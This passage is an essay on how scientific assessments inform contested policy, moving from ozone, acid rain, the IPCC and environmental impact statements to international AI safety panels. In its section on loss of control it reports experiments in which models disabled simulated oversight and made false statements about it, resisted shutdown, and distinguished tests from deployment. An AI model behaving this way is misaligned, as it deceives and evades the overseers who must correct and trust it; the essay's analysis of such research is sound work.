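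Values also enter the research itself, often in ways that are hard to foresee. Elliott, in *Roles for Socially-Engaged Philosophy of Science in Environmental Policy*, gives the example of testing a chemical on rats. Scientists must decide how to extrapolate from rats to people, from high doses to low ones, and from healthy adults to pregnant women. The evidence doesn't determine these choices, and a legislature couldn't settle them all before the study began. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, thinks recognising such values can help resolve some controversies faster.

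*Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how two critics attacked the "hockey stick", a graph of past temperatures that stays roughly flat for centuries and then rises sharply. The critics mainly wanted to avoid accepting a false reconstruction, while the climate scientists who replied also worried about rejecting a true one. People who fear needless regulation have reason to demand stronger evidence than people who fear unchecked warming. Readers of AI safety tests face the same choice between errors, and it might help if they said which error worries them more.

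The Yucca Mountain case also supports a less gloomy conclusion than Sarewitz draws. The long agreement on a low figure came from a small group working for an agency that wanted the site, and political controversy led to the tunnel that exposed their overconfidence. Later attempts to repeat the water analysis gave inconsistent results, so the new range may be wrong too. The wider range is still an improvement, because it reflects uncertainty that the earlier estimate left out. Sarewitz's examples can't show how often science makes disputes worse, because he chose well-known controversies, and disputes that research settles quickly seldom become well known.

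### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) explain an assessment's influence by whether its users judge it salient, credible and legitimate. Users find an assessment salient if it is relevant to a decision they face, credible if they think the science is sound, and legitimate if they think the process was fair and took their concerns into account. Audiences can judge the same assessment differently. For example, a state geologist may trust a peer-reviewed map of an aquifer that local farmers reject because nobody asked them about their wells.

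Cash and colleagues argue that an assessment must reach some minimum on all three. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, had little effect because the governments it was meant for weren't interested in the questions its scientists asked. Raising one quality can lower another:

| Choice | What it can improve | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Let officials help choose the questions | Salience | Credibility, if the science looks political |
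| Keep scientists away from officials | Credibility | Salience, if they answer questions nobody asked |
| Invite many more groups | Legitimacy | Salience, if the subject drifts from the decision |
| Exclude sceptics and outsiders | Credibility with specialists | Legitimacy with everyone else |

Sometimes one choice improves all three qualities. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and state managers chose the questions for a computer model of their aquifer, such as what would happen if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Federal and university scientists built the model, and local technicians supplied measurements from wells. A district manager and a county adviser, who answered to both local people and outside institutions, kept the groups talking. Several districts in Texas had no such links, and by the late 1990s their managers lacked the evidence to persuade farmers that limits on pumping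 were worthwhile. According to the abstract of *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), efforts are more likely to work when they increase all three qualities at once.

Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, first expected the contents of reports to explain most of their influence. After the first round of case studies, they decided that the process mattered more, including who took part and what participants learned from one another before and after publication. They describe salience, credibility and legitimacy as necessary but not sufficient for influence, and say that they set out to explore propositions rather than test them.

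That modesty is warranted because the framework is easy to apply with hindsight. When an assessment fails, someone has nearly always called it irrelevant, unsound or unfair. A proper test would record each audience's opinion of an assessment before anyone knew whether it would change policy. The framework still helps people designing an assessment notice matters that scientists tend to neglect.

### Ozone

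In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet light. *Policy for science for policy* (Pielke and Betsill, 1997) traces the US government's response. A task force quickly called the gases a legitimate cause for concern, and government lawyers found that no agency had authority over some of their uses. In 1977 Congress filled the gap by requiring the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance whose effect on the stratosphere "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Congress had therefore decided how much evidence would be enough to require regulation before scientists had finished their work.

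The EPA kept that duty despite a change of administration and new scientific findings. In 1980 the agency acknowledged the danger and called for a freeze on production, but the Reagan administration had little enthusiasm for further rules. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study suggested that the threat was somewhat smaller than scientists had thought, which helped members of Congress who wanted to limit the EPA to research. Senator Robert Stafford led a successful effort to keep the duty to regulate. An environmental group sued the agency in 1984 for failing to act, and Pielke and Betsill credit the lawsuit and its settlement with bringing the United States back into international negotiations.

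British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and a large international assessment followed in 1986. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol the next year, before researchers had firmly established the cause of the hole. The treaty required governments to make an initial 50% cut in the main CFCs and to review its terms against new assessments at least every four years. Panels covered the atmosphere, the effects of ozone loss, and the available substitutes. Engineers from industry served on the technical panel, so people who would have to use the substitutes could tell negotiators which ones worked. Governments later turned the cut into a phase-out.

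Sarewitz accepts that ozone is the most obvious counterexample to his argument, but he thinks it was an easy case. One family of chemicals did most of the damage, governments already wanted reductions, and the manufacturer DuPont had developed alternatives. These conditions helped, but the 1977 law also supports part of his remedy. Congress decided early how much proof to require, an important question of values, and did so without silencing the scientific debate. The evidence remained useful afterwards because it bore on an existing duty.

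### A computer model that both sides could question

Acid rain was a harder problem because wind carried sulphur from power stations across Europe, including across the Iron Curtain, so no country could solve it alone. In 1985, governments in the European air pollution treaty agreed to each cut sulphur emissions by 30%, and many wanted a uniform 60% cut next. *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007) describes how a computer model called RAINS changed their minds.

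Researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), in Austria, began the RAINS model in 1983. Scientific organisations in both East and West funded the institute, which made it harder to dismiss the model as one country's propaganda. RAINS calculated how much each country would emit and what cuts would cost, where the wind would carry the pollution, and how much damage it would do there. The damage estimates depended on critical loads. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines a critical load as the most pollution an ecosystem can receive each year without likely long-term harm. Limestone soils neutralise acid, so they have higher critical loads than thin granite soils.

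A simplified example shows why this mattered. Suppose Countries A and B each emit 100,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. Half of A's emissions fall on sensitive lakes, compared with a tenth of B's. Removing a tonne costs €500 in A and €1,000 in B.

- If both countries cut by 60%, the lakes receive 36,000 tonnes less, and the bill is €90 million.
- If only A cuts, by 72%, the lakes also receive 36,000 tonnes less, and the bill is €36 million.

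The targeted plan protects the lakes equally well for 40% of the price. But A now pays €36 million instead of €30 million, while B pays nothing, and A's government will want to know why. The model can't determine whether that split is fair, but it shows both governments exactly what they disagree about.

In 1992 negotiators asked IIASA to compare several scenarios. The next agreement was based on a scenario in which the share of ecosystems receiving more sulphur than they could tolerate fell from 30% in 1990 to 7%. In 1994, 33 governments signed the agreement after minor changes. Hordijk and Amann estimate that the agreement saved several billion euros a year compared with equal cuts. A 1999 agreement covered four pollutants and three kinds of damage at once.

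Each country could meet with the modellers to check the figures IIASA used for it, and anyone could use the model online. Officials could ask what a proposal would cost and usually get an answer within minutes. The Swedish research institute IVL also says that regular contact between scientists and policymakers inside the treaty built trust and legitimacy. In Cash's terms, the model was salient because negotiators chose the scenarios, and the checks by each country made it more credible and legitimate.

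Hordijk and Amann led the work on the RAINS model, so they have a reason to credit it generously. European sulphur emissions fell by more than 60% in twenty years, but some of the fall came from changes in how countries produced energy. A case study in the book by Clark and colleagues finds that acid rain assessments gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe largely because the political setting changed, while the assessments changed much less. RAINS probably helped governments that already wanted an agreement to find a cheaper one, but the case is weaker evidence that a good model can make governments want one.

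### Half a billion dollars of acid rain research

In 1980 the US Congress authorised the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), a ten-year study of the causes and effects of acid rain. It cost about half a billion dollars, according to The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain*. Its 1987 interim assessment caused a dispute because the summary counted lakes as acidified only below a pH of 5. Critics pointed out that some species begin to suffer in less acidic water. Applying a higher cut-off to the same data would have increased the number of lakes counted as acidified.

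Congress capped sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1990 without waiting for the integrated assessment, as *Integrated assessment models as a basis for air pollution negotiations* points out in its comparison with Europe. Russell, in *NAPAP*, praises the programme's research as unprecedented but judges its influence on the law "virtually nil". He blames this partly on a failure to assess the findings adequately. A thorough survey of lakes did not by itself show what a given cut in emissions would achieve, which senators needed to know when deciding how to vote.

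The Scientist instead calls the 1990 law the programme's legacy. The research may well have kept acid rain on the political agenda, and its early results reached people involved in the debate. But the timing favours Russell's view of the final assessment, which came after Congress had made its decision and so could hardly have guided it.

The law worked anyway. It let companies that could cut emissions cheaply sell their spare pollution allowances to those that couldn't, so legislators could set a national limit without deciding which power stations should make the cuts. This is close to the kind of option Sarewitz and Pielke have in mind, one that lets opponents compromise while still disagreeing. According to the White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health*, NAPAP later reported that the programme had far exceeded its goals at a fraction of the predicted cost.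 NAPAP's scientists thus had a clearer role after the decision, when they could compare the programme's results with what had been promised.

### The IPCC's negotiated summaries

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988, tries to involve governments in its assessments without letting them write the scientific findings. Governments nominate authors, who review published research rather than doing their own. Outside experts comment on a first draft, experts and governments comment on a second, and the authors answer each comment in writing. The 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors and drew about 78,000 comments. Governments then approve its summary for policymakers line by line, while the authors check that every change agrees with the full report.

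This procedure makes it difficult for a government to disown the summary later, but it also gives every government some power to remove an inconvenient passage. In 2014, governments could not agree on how to group countries by income and deleted charts of emissions by group from one summary. The data stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. The procedure kept the summary legitimate among governments but made it somewhat less useful. The UN's scientific panel on AI also has to decide how closely to involve governments.

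Not everyone considered the process fair, even with government approval. According to Cash and colleagues, participants from developing countries complained in the IPCC's early years that it included too few of their scientists and perspectives. Miller and Erickson argue more broadly, in *The Politics of Bridging Scales and Epistemologies*, that assessors often help exclude people from global decisions when they present science as a single unified view.

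The IPCC also tells its authors how to express uncertainty. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the quality of the evidence and how consistent it is. Likelihood terms stand for probabilities, with "likely" meaning at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Readers can therefore track a conclusion over time. The statement that people caused most of the recent warming went from "likely" in 2001 to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. However, the public tends to read "very likely" as meaning well under 90% unless the number appears beside it.

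Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is a good test of Sarewitz's pessimism. He noted in 2004 that the IPCC's range of 1.5 to 4.5°C had not changed in over two decades, despite far better models. In 2021, further research allowed the IPCC to narrow the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, but American politicians remained deeply divided over how to respond to warming. Some scientists had been similarly divided. The Cato Institute's *When Scientists Politicize Science* reports that many scientists' verdicts on a 2003 climate paper matched their public positions on the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions.

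### The environmental impact statement

An environmental impact statement concerns one decision, which makes it a closer model for judging whether to release a particular AI system than an assessment of a whole problem, such as the IPCC's. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required US federal agencies to write an impact statement before they approve a project that would significantly affect the environment. The law requires officials to examine the harm before they decide, but it doesn't forbid harmful projects.

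The review of a proposed 88-mile railway for carrying crude oil out of Utah shows the procedure. In 2019 the federal Surface Transportation Board began scoping, in which an agency asks the public and other officials which effects it should study. It then compared three possible routes and the option of building nothing. The Board published a draft statement in 2020, held public meetings and received more than 1,900 comments. In 2021 it published the final statement, which included written responses to the comments and ran to more than 3,600 pages. The Board approved the railway that December. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued, arguing that the Board should have examined more closely the oil drilling and refining the railway would encourage. They won in an appeals court in 2023, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 2025.

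Delay is the best-documented drawback of this procedure. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average. Lawsuits can add years. The Breakthrough Institute, which wants faster permits, found that agencies won about 80% of the appeals decided between 2013 and 2022, and that the appeals ended an average of 4.2 years after the agency published its review. An agency that fears a lawsuit has good reason to make its review longer, even if no official will read the added pages.

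The reviews' influence on decisions is much harder to measure. Government auditors reported in 2014 that agencies kept little data on what the reviews cost or achieved. Agencies often alter a project early, for instance by moving a road away from a wetland, so that its effects are too small to require a full statement. Counts of statements or court victories miss these improvements. But some agencies have clearly used the statement to justify a choice they had already made. The record doesn't show that the process usually changes decisions, or that it is only paperwork.

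US law changed substantially in 2025. The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the common rules that had bound agencies since 1978. Several agencies dropped the requirement to publish a draft for comment, though by statute they must still invite comments when they announce that they will prepare a statement. In the railway case, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what to study and in how much detail. Congress then allowed a project's sponsor to pay 125% of the expected cost of a review in return for a statement within a year. These changes will probably reduce delay, but they give outsiders less power to make officials answer criticism.

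### Model reports in Europe

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, provides for a similar document from developers of the most advanced models. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a model report that explains which serious risks it studied, what it found, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

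| Step | US impact statement before 2025 | Model report under the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Public helps choose which effects to study | Developer studies four listed risks and looks for others |
| Alternatives | Agency compares several options, including no project | Developer justifies going ahead, with no duty to compare options |
| Draft | Agency publishes it | No public draft |
| Comment | Anyone may comment, usually for at least 45 days | Outside evaluators test the model, with some exceptions |
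| Written response | Agency answers substantive comments | No duty to answer the public |
| Decision | Agency decides and publishes its reasons | Developer decides and reports to the AI Office |
| Review | People affected can sue | AI Office can demand information and impose fines |

The four listed risks are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers must publish a summary of the report only if it is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they can remove sensitive details. The process is much faster and more private than the one for an impact statement. The most important difference is that the company that wants to release the model also judges whether it is safe enough.

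*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recounts how, by the early 1980s, US federal agencies were producing very different estimates of chemical risks from the same studies. In 1983 the National Academy of Sciences recommended separating risk assessment (estimating how large a danger is and how certain that estimate is) from risk management (deciding what to do about it). When the same people do both, they may adjust their risk estimate to suit their decision. Elliott shows that the two can't be fully separated, because choosing how to extrapolate from rats to humans already involves values. Even so, an AI developer could have one team estimate the risk and another decide on release, and let outsiders see both teams' reasons.

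In the model report, the developer must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for accepting the risk would no longer hold. Impact statements could use the same feature. Railway approvals rarely state such conditions so explicitly. If the AI Office published the developer's conditions, critics could watch for them instead of repeating the original argument about release.

### What AI can borrow

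AI developers could easily copy the comparison of alternatives used in environmental assessments. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, people argued over whether the model was dangerous. A published comparison of a general release, a release to defenders, and a delay would have shifted some of that argument to what each option offered and to whom. Readers who disagree about the danger might still prefer the same option, as the sceptical and concerned forecasters of 2023 sometimes did.

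Public comment is harder to fit in because models change so quickly. If the length of task that a model can complete doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold during a one-year review and more than ten-thousandfold during a 4.5-year one. But evaluators use the same methods on successive models, so an institute could publish its plan for testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks, answer criticisms in writing, and apply the revised plan to each new model within days. Critics would then have committed to a view of the test before knowing its result. The institute would have to keep replacing tests that models recognise or developers train on.

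Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because nobody outside a company can test an unreleased model without the company's permission. European governments, by contrast, could check the data that RAINS used about their own countries, and independent stations could measure the sulphur in the rain. A handful of developers also control access to the strongest models, run most of the tests and profit from the results, whereas the oceanographers and biologists worked for separate institutions. The Yucca Mountain estimate stayed too low for years under similar conditions, though nobody was necessarily dishonest. Reviewers who can demand a new test, like those who pressed for the tunnel, would help more than reviewers who can only comment on existing ones.

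AI evaluators can test some of their predictions sooner than many environmental forecasters can. Rayner and Sarewitz point out in *Policy Making in the Post-Truth World* that river pilots and surgeons learn from quick feedback, whereas policy experts seldom find out clearly whether they were right. An evaluator who predicts that a model can break into a certain kind of network may learn within weeks whether it can, but someone who predicts the loss of human control may never get feedback in time to use it.

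AI also lacks an agreed physical measure of danger. Ozone scientists could measure the thickness of the ozone layer, and RAINS users could compare the sulphur falling on a forest with the forest's critical load. The EU uses the amount of computing used to train a model as a first sign that it may pose serious risks. Regulators can calculate that amount, but two models trained with equal computing can behave very differently, and small changes after training can make a safe model unsafe.

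A better unit of measurement would not end the argument. Physicists agree on how to measure a radiation dose, but people still disagree about the harm from small doses. Since the 1950s regulators have assumed that even a very small dose slightly raises the risk of cancer, while critics think there is a level below which radiation does no harm. Small doses cause too few extra cancers, if any, for studies to settle the matter easily, and the two assumptions can give risk estimates that differ by orders of magnitude. In an order that cited no new evidence about radiation, President Trump told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in May 2025 to reconsider its assumption as part of a plan to quadruple US nuclear capacity by 2050.

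## Scientific panels on AI

Two international bodies now review the evidence on AI for governments. The International AI Safety Report began after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and focuses on risks from the most capable models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI started work in 2026 and covers both benefits and risks, but not military uses. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so differences in how the two describe the same risk are more likely to come from their procedures than from their leadership.

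### The International AI Safety Report

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, McDermid and colleagues, 2024) had contributions from 75 experts. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025 with about 100, and the second in February 2026.

Governments nominate advisers to the Safety Report, while a team of more than 30 writers under Bengio decides what goes into it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, and to senior researchers, civil society groups and companies. The 18 industry reviewers of the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers accept the comments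 they find appropriate, and Bengio has final responsibility.

People from opposing camps take part. Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers and Arvind Narayanan a senior adviser, while Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, was an informal reviewer. The writers warn that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any contributor, including the chair. On some subjects, such as jobs, they describe the competing views and try to explain them.

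The Safety Report can cite sources that haven't passed peer review. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) explains that the report's writers judge a source by its originality, its impact, and how openly it discusses its methods, limits and opposing views. An asterisk marks each source that an AI company published or that has more than half its authors working at one. This rule is useful but has gaps. A paper with exactly half its authors from a company gets no asterisk. The executive summary cites no sources, so people who read only the summary never see an asterisk. The report also has no mark for AISI, which provides part of its secretariat and some of its evidence.

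*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025) introduced shorter updates because the field moves too fast for a yearly publication. Two updates came out, in October and November 2025. The 2026 edition covers evidence from before December 2025, so if the next edition appears in February 2027, that evidence will be at least 14 months old by then.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people applied for its 40 places. Guterres explains in *Statement by the Secretary-General* that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. He recommended 40, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 to three-year terms. No country may have more than two members. The panel elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

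Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides settled on a vague resolution that left the panel's working methods open.

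The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July, after about a month and a half of writing, according to Ressa. It plans to publish further reports every year and shorter briefs on urgent subjects. The next report is due for a meeting in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* web page.

| | Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
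| Governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on the draft | Appoint the members but don't approve the text |
| Companies | Comment on the draft | Have no formal review; four members work mainly for US technology companies |
| Company sources | Allowed, with an asterisk | Allowed, with no special mark |
| Who settles the text | Writers and chair | Members, by "broad consensus" |
| Frequency | Yearly, with updates | Yearly, with briefs |

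The Safety Report involves governments during drafting, while the UN involves them in appointing panel members. The IPCC does both, and each round of its reports takes six or seven years.

### From company results to international findings

Much of the evidence in both reports comes from developers, and the wording doesn't always show it. In a list of recent developments, Bengio and colleagues write that security analyses by AI companies indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. Two pages later, in the executive summary, they write that such groups "are actively using general-purpose AI in their operations", without mentioning the companies. The UN panel writes that criminals "have been documented" doing so. The claim is probably true, but often only the company whose AI is being used can count such cases, and a reader of either summary wouldn't know that companies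 had done the counting.

The UN panel's account of Mythos Preview relies even more on the developer. A long box describes a 27-year-old flaw in one operating system and a 16-year-old flaw in a video program, which automated tools had failed to detect despite running the affected code five million times. The panel credits these finds to "a model" or "advanced preview models". For its figures on flaws, it cites Anthropic's announcement and an article by Mozilla, which had used the model on its Firefox browser. It reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The panel calls this a surge of 1,000%, although its own figures imply at least 1,300%. It doesn't mention AISI's tests of the model or Fort's objections, published in April. The panel's finding may still be correct, since Epoch AI later judged the model a large improvement. But readers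 would learn more from Epoch AI's review than from the UN panel's about whether outsiders had checked Anthropic's claims.

The figures on how fast AI agents are improving come from a different kind of source, METR's research. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of task agents can manage has doubled about every seven months since 2019. The UN panel, with newer data, gives four to seven months. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) counts this as "developer-adjacent" evidence, which seems harsh on METR, given its public criticism of Anthropic's risk report. The UN panel adds that, if the trend continues, agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. The panel made that extrapolation itself, and forecasters who accept METR's measurements still disagree about how the trend will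 continue.

The two reports also provide little independent confirmation of each other. The UN panel repeatedly cites the Safety Report, for instance when it warns that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Two members of the panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. A government that finds the same statement in both should count it as roughly one opinion.

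### Two ways to describe loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it, and say that current systems lack the capabilities for this. They discuss separately what a system can do, whether it tends to use those abilities against people's intentions, and how much access people give it. They conclude that there isn't enough evidence to tell whether the behaviour of today's models will grow into such a risk.

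The UN panel uses the term "loss of control" without defining it and doesn't say whether today's systems could cause it. It writes that the risk "grows significantly" as people give agents more freedom, and that reliable methods of keeping control are lacking. Its examples of subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions include productivity, jobs and AI-assisted pandemics, but not loss of control, even though experts' estimates of it differ enormously.

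This difference is partly due to timing. The Safety Report's evidence ends in November 2025, while the UN panel's ends in May 2026, after Mythos Preview. When Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents "reliably fail on longer tasks", they were describing models that developers have since replaced with much better ones.

The two bodies also describe similar experiments differently. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and that the models then disabled simulated oversight and made false statements about it. The UN panel writes that AI systems in laboratories "have been shown to violate their safety instructions to avoid being shut down". The panel does not mention what the researchers had told the models to do, which a sceptic would ask about first.

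The panels also use different verbs. Bengio and colleagues write that models "distinguish between test settings and real-world deployment", and add that they use such terms only to describe observable outputs, without assuming anything about consciousness. They cite outside evaluators as evidence, along with system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI, which they mark with asterisks. The UN panel writes that models "may understand when they are being tested". Summerfield and colleagues had objected to this kind of language, because people who doubt that a model understands anything may reject a finding they would otherwise accept.

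The panel's most quoted statement on the subject is that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. The Standard reported that Bengio also said science couldn't guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Almost anyone can agree with the panel's statement, including the sceptical and the concerned forecasters of 2023. It is true and important, but a minister couldn't learn from it that there are two groups or which one to believe.

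### What a consensus text leaves out

The UN panel has a mandate to document disagreement as well as consensus. Its report instead presents "a broad consensus among its members", with a note that no member has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues complain that this obscures the disputes that a scientific panel exists to show. They want the panel to set out competing views with the evidence for each, explain how it treats minority positions, and use standard terms for how confident it is.

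Ressa explained the panel's caution at a press briefing. According to the United Nations transcript, she said that when 40 scientists from different backgrounds have to agree, they move towards the centre, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The National also reported that the panel was deliberately cautious. There is a good case for this caution, because a first report that every member could defend was harder for a hostile government to dismiss, and the 40 members had never worked together and had only a few months.

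A panel report limited to claims that every member accepts is a minimum estimate of the risk only if all the omitted claims were more alarming. The same rule also excludes reassuring claims that some members believe and others reject, such as the view that people will always be able to switch AI off. Readers can't tell how much more risk the members see than the report describes, or whether some see less.

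The panel did record disagreement on economics. It reports forecasts that range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output grows tenfold while wages fall sharply. It cites an American study that found a relative drop of about 15% in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect. It also cites a survey in which most of the experts' disagreement remained even when they assumed the same pace of AI progress. They disagreed mainly about how labour markets would absorb it.

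This detail lets readers check the co-chairs' claims. At the briefing, Bengio said that economists typically reach different conclusions because they have different pictures of where AI is going. The survey in his own panel's report is evidence against this. He may be right about the economists he has talked to, and the Safety Report offers a similar explanation. But readers can debate the disagreement only because the panel recorded it. The panel could do the same for loss of control by asking members for their estimates under slow and fast AI progress and publishing the range.

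### Who might influence the panel

Tucker and colleagues ask whether governments can filter the panel's reports, as they can the IPCC's summaries. One of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism comes partly from someone who supported creating it. The United Nations says the panel's findings don't need its approval. Members have also promised not to accept instructions from governments. But governments appointed them, and Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated.

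The UN may also influence the panel. Oweke writes that governments didn't want the UN's digital office to support the panel, but the office now coordinates the panel's secretariat. Tucker and colleagues object because the office has its own policies to promote. The panel replies that its drafting staff answer to the members on content, and the UN adds that the secretariat doesn't direct the science.

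Tucker and colleagues also complain that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophe ahead of the harms of existing systems. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members, and that readers can't tell whether it reflects a considered judgement or the panel's membership. The complaint about emphasis is their weakest, because the panel discusses child abuse images, deepfakes, jobs and the thousands of languages that AI serves badly at some length. But they are right that the panel doesn't explain how it chose its subjects.

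Money has caused the most trouble. The panel names Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors, but doesn't say how much each gave or on what conditions. The United Nations requires members to disclose their interests, but Tucker and colleagues found no public declarations. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A conflict of interest doesn't prove that anyone changed a finding. Tucker and colleagues had said in July that the missing details were not evidence of capture, and the panel's report warns about developers' power and calls their ability to prevent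 misuse "currently insufficient". But the UN had offered disclosure as a safeguard of the panel's impartiality, and that safeguard does little for public trust when people learn about the panel's ties from a journalist.

### A conference as an alternative

Bommasani, who was also one of the Safety Report's writers, thinks that summarising evidence and forming a consensus are separate jobs. He considers the Safety Report the best summary available and would limit it to that role. He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to work on forming the consensus. More than 16,000 people attended it in 2024, and it already has online tools for open review. He admires how IPCC authors reach agreement by reasoning instead of voting, and describe the remaining uncertainty in standard terms when they can't agree. He wrote before the UN panel existed in its present form.

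A large conference such as NeurIPS could show the spread of opinion among researchers much better than a panel of 40 can. But NeurIPS has its own conflicts of interest, since it depends heavily on money from the AI industry and many industry staff attend. Bommasani acknowledges this and thinks NeurIPS could handle it much as it handles conflicts in peer review. That seems optimistic, because a reviewer can decline to judge a colleague's paper, but researchers in a field that industry largely funds can't all decline to judge AI. NeurIPS would also have little standing with governments, which had no part in choosing its members. Its attendees know how models work, but many of the disputed questions are about hospitals, labour markets and power grids.

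### Have the reports changed any minds?

Little evidence suggests that either report has changed a government's position. American policy did change, but for other reasons. Bommasani recalls that Vice President Kamala Harris promised at the 2023 summit to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". In February 2025, shortly after the first full Safety Report, her successor JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. An election had taken place between the two speeches. The 2026 Safety Report does not name the United States among its nominating countries, but the list is incomplete and the report gives no reason for the omission.

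The United States opposed the UN panel more plainly. Desmarais (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. Yet in June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days because of a jailbreak. A government can evidently reject an international assessment and still act within days on a specific finding about one product.

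The governments that support the panel haven't obviously changed their positions either. When the Assembly appointed the members, China asked the panel to focus on helping countries build their own capacity, and Iran asked it to listen to developing countries. Neither request depended on anything the panel might find. Governments discussed the preliminary report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue can't make or enforce rules, and five months later it is too early to trace any national policy to it.

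The best evidence of reduced disagreement comes from Ressa, who said that scientists from every region "looked at the same evidence and arrived at the same place", and that national differences had not been the hardest part. But nobody measured the members' views before and after. The forecasters of 2023 could probably have written a joint statement too, even though their estimates had hardly moved. Before the meeting in May 2027, the UN panel could ask its members for anonymous estimates on a few disputed questions, ask again when the next report is finished, and publish both sets of answers.

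## Investigations run jointly by opponents

Opponents in a dispute can produce or check evidence together, whereas scientific panels mostly review evidence that other people have produced. If both sides help choose the question and the method before anyone knows the answer, neither can easily dismiss the result as the other side's work.

### Four ways to investigate together

The sceptical and concerned forecasters worked together in 2023 in an adversarial collaboration, a research design that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted. In this design, opponents sometimes ask a neutral colleague to run the study, and they publish the data together even if they interpret it differently.

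Mediators developed joint fact-finding for public disputes over issues like water and land. The people affected list what they need to know, choose experts they all accept, and question those experts as the work proceeds. Nebraska's farmers and water managers did much of this when they planned the model of their aquifer. They had good reason to cooperate because they would go on sharing the water, but someone who gains from delay has much less reason to do so.

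In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a more formal procedure, now known as the science court. An advocate for each side submits statements of fact. Any statement the other side accepts stands, and the advocates cross-examine each other about the rest before scientists from neighbouring fields, who act as judges. The judges publish a verdict on each disputed statement but recommend no policy. At a hearing on Mythos Preview, both advocates would probably have accepted AISI's count of completed attacks and argued about whether the model threatens well-defended networks.

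Nobody has fully tested the science court. In 1977 Minnesota's governor proposed one for a dispute between farmers and electricity cooperatives over a high-voltage power line, but the two sides never agreed on terms. A science court also depends on people being able to fully separate facts from values, and Elliott's example of the rat tests shows that they can't.

The fourth design is a permanent research body that both sides pay for and neither controls.

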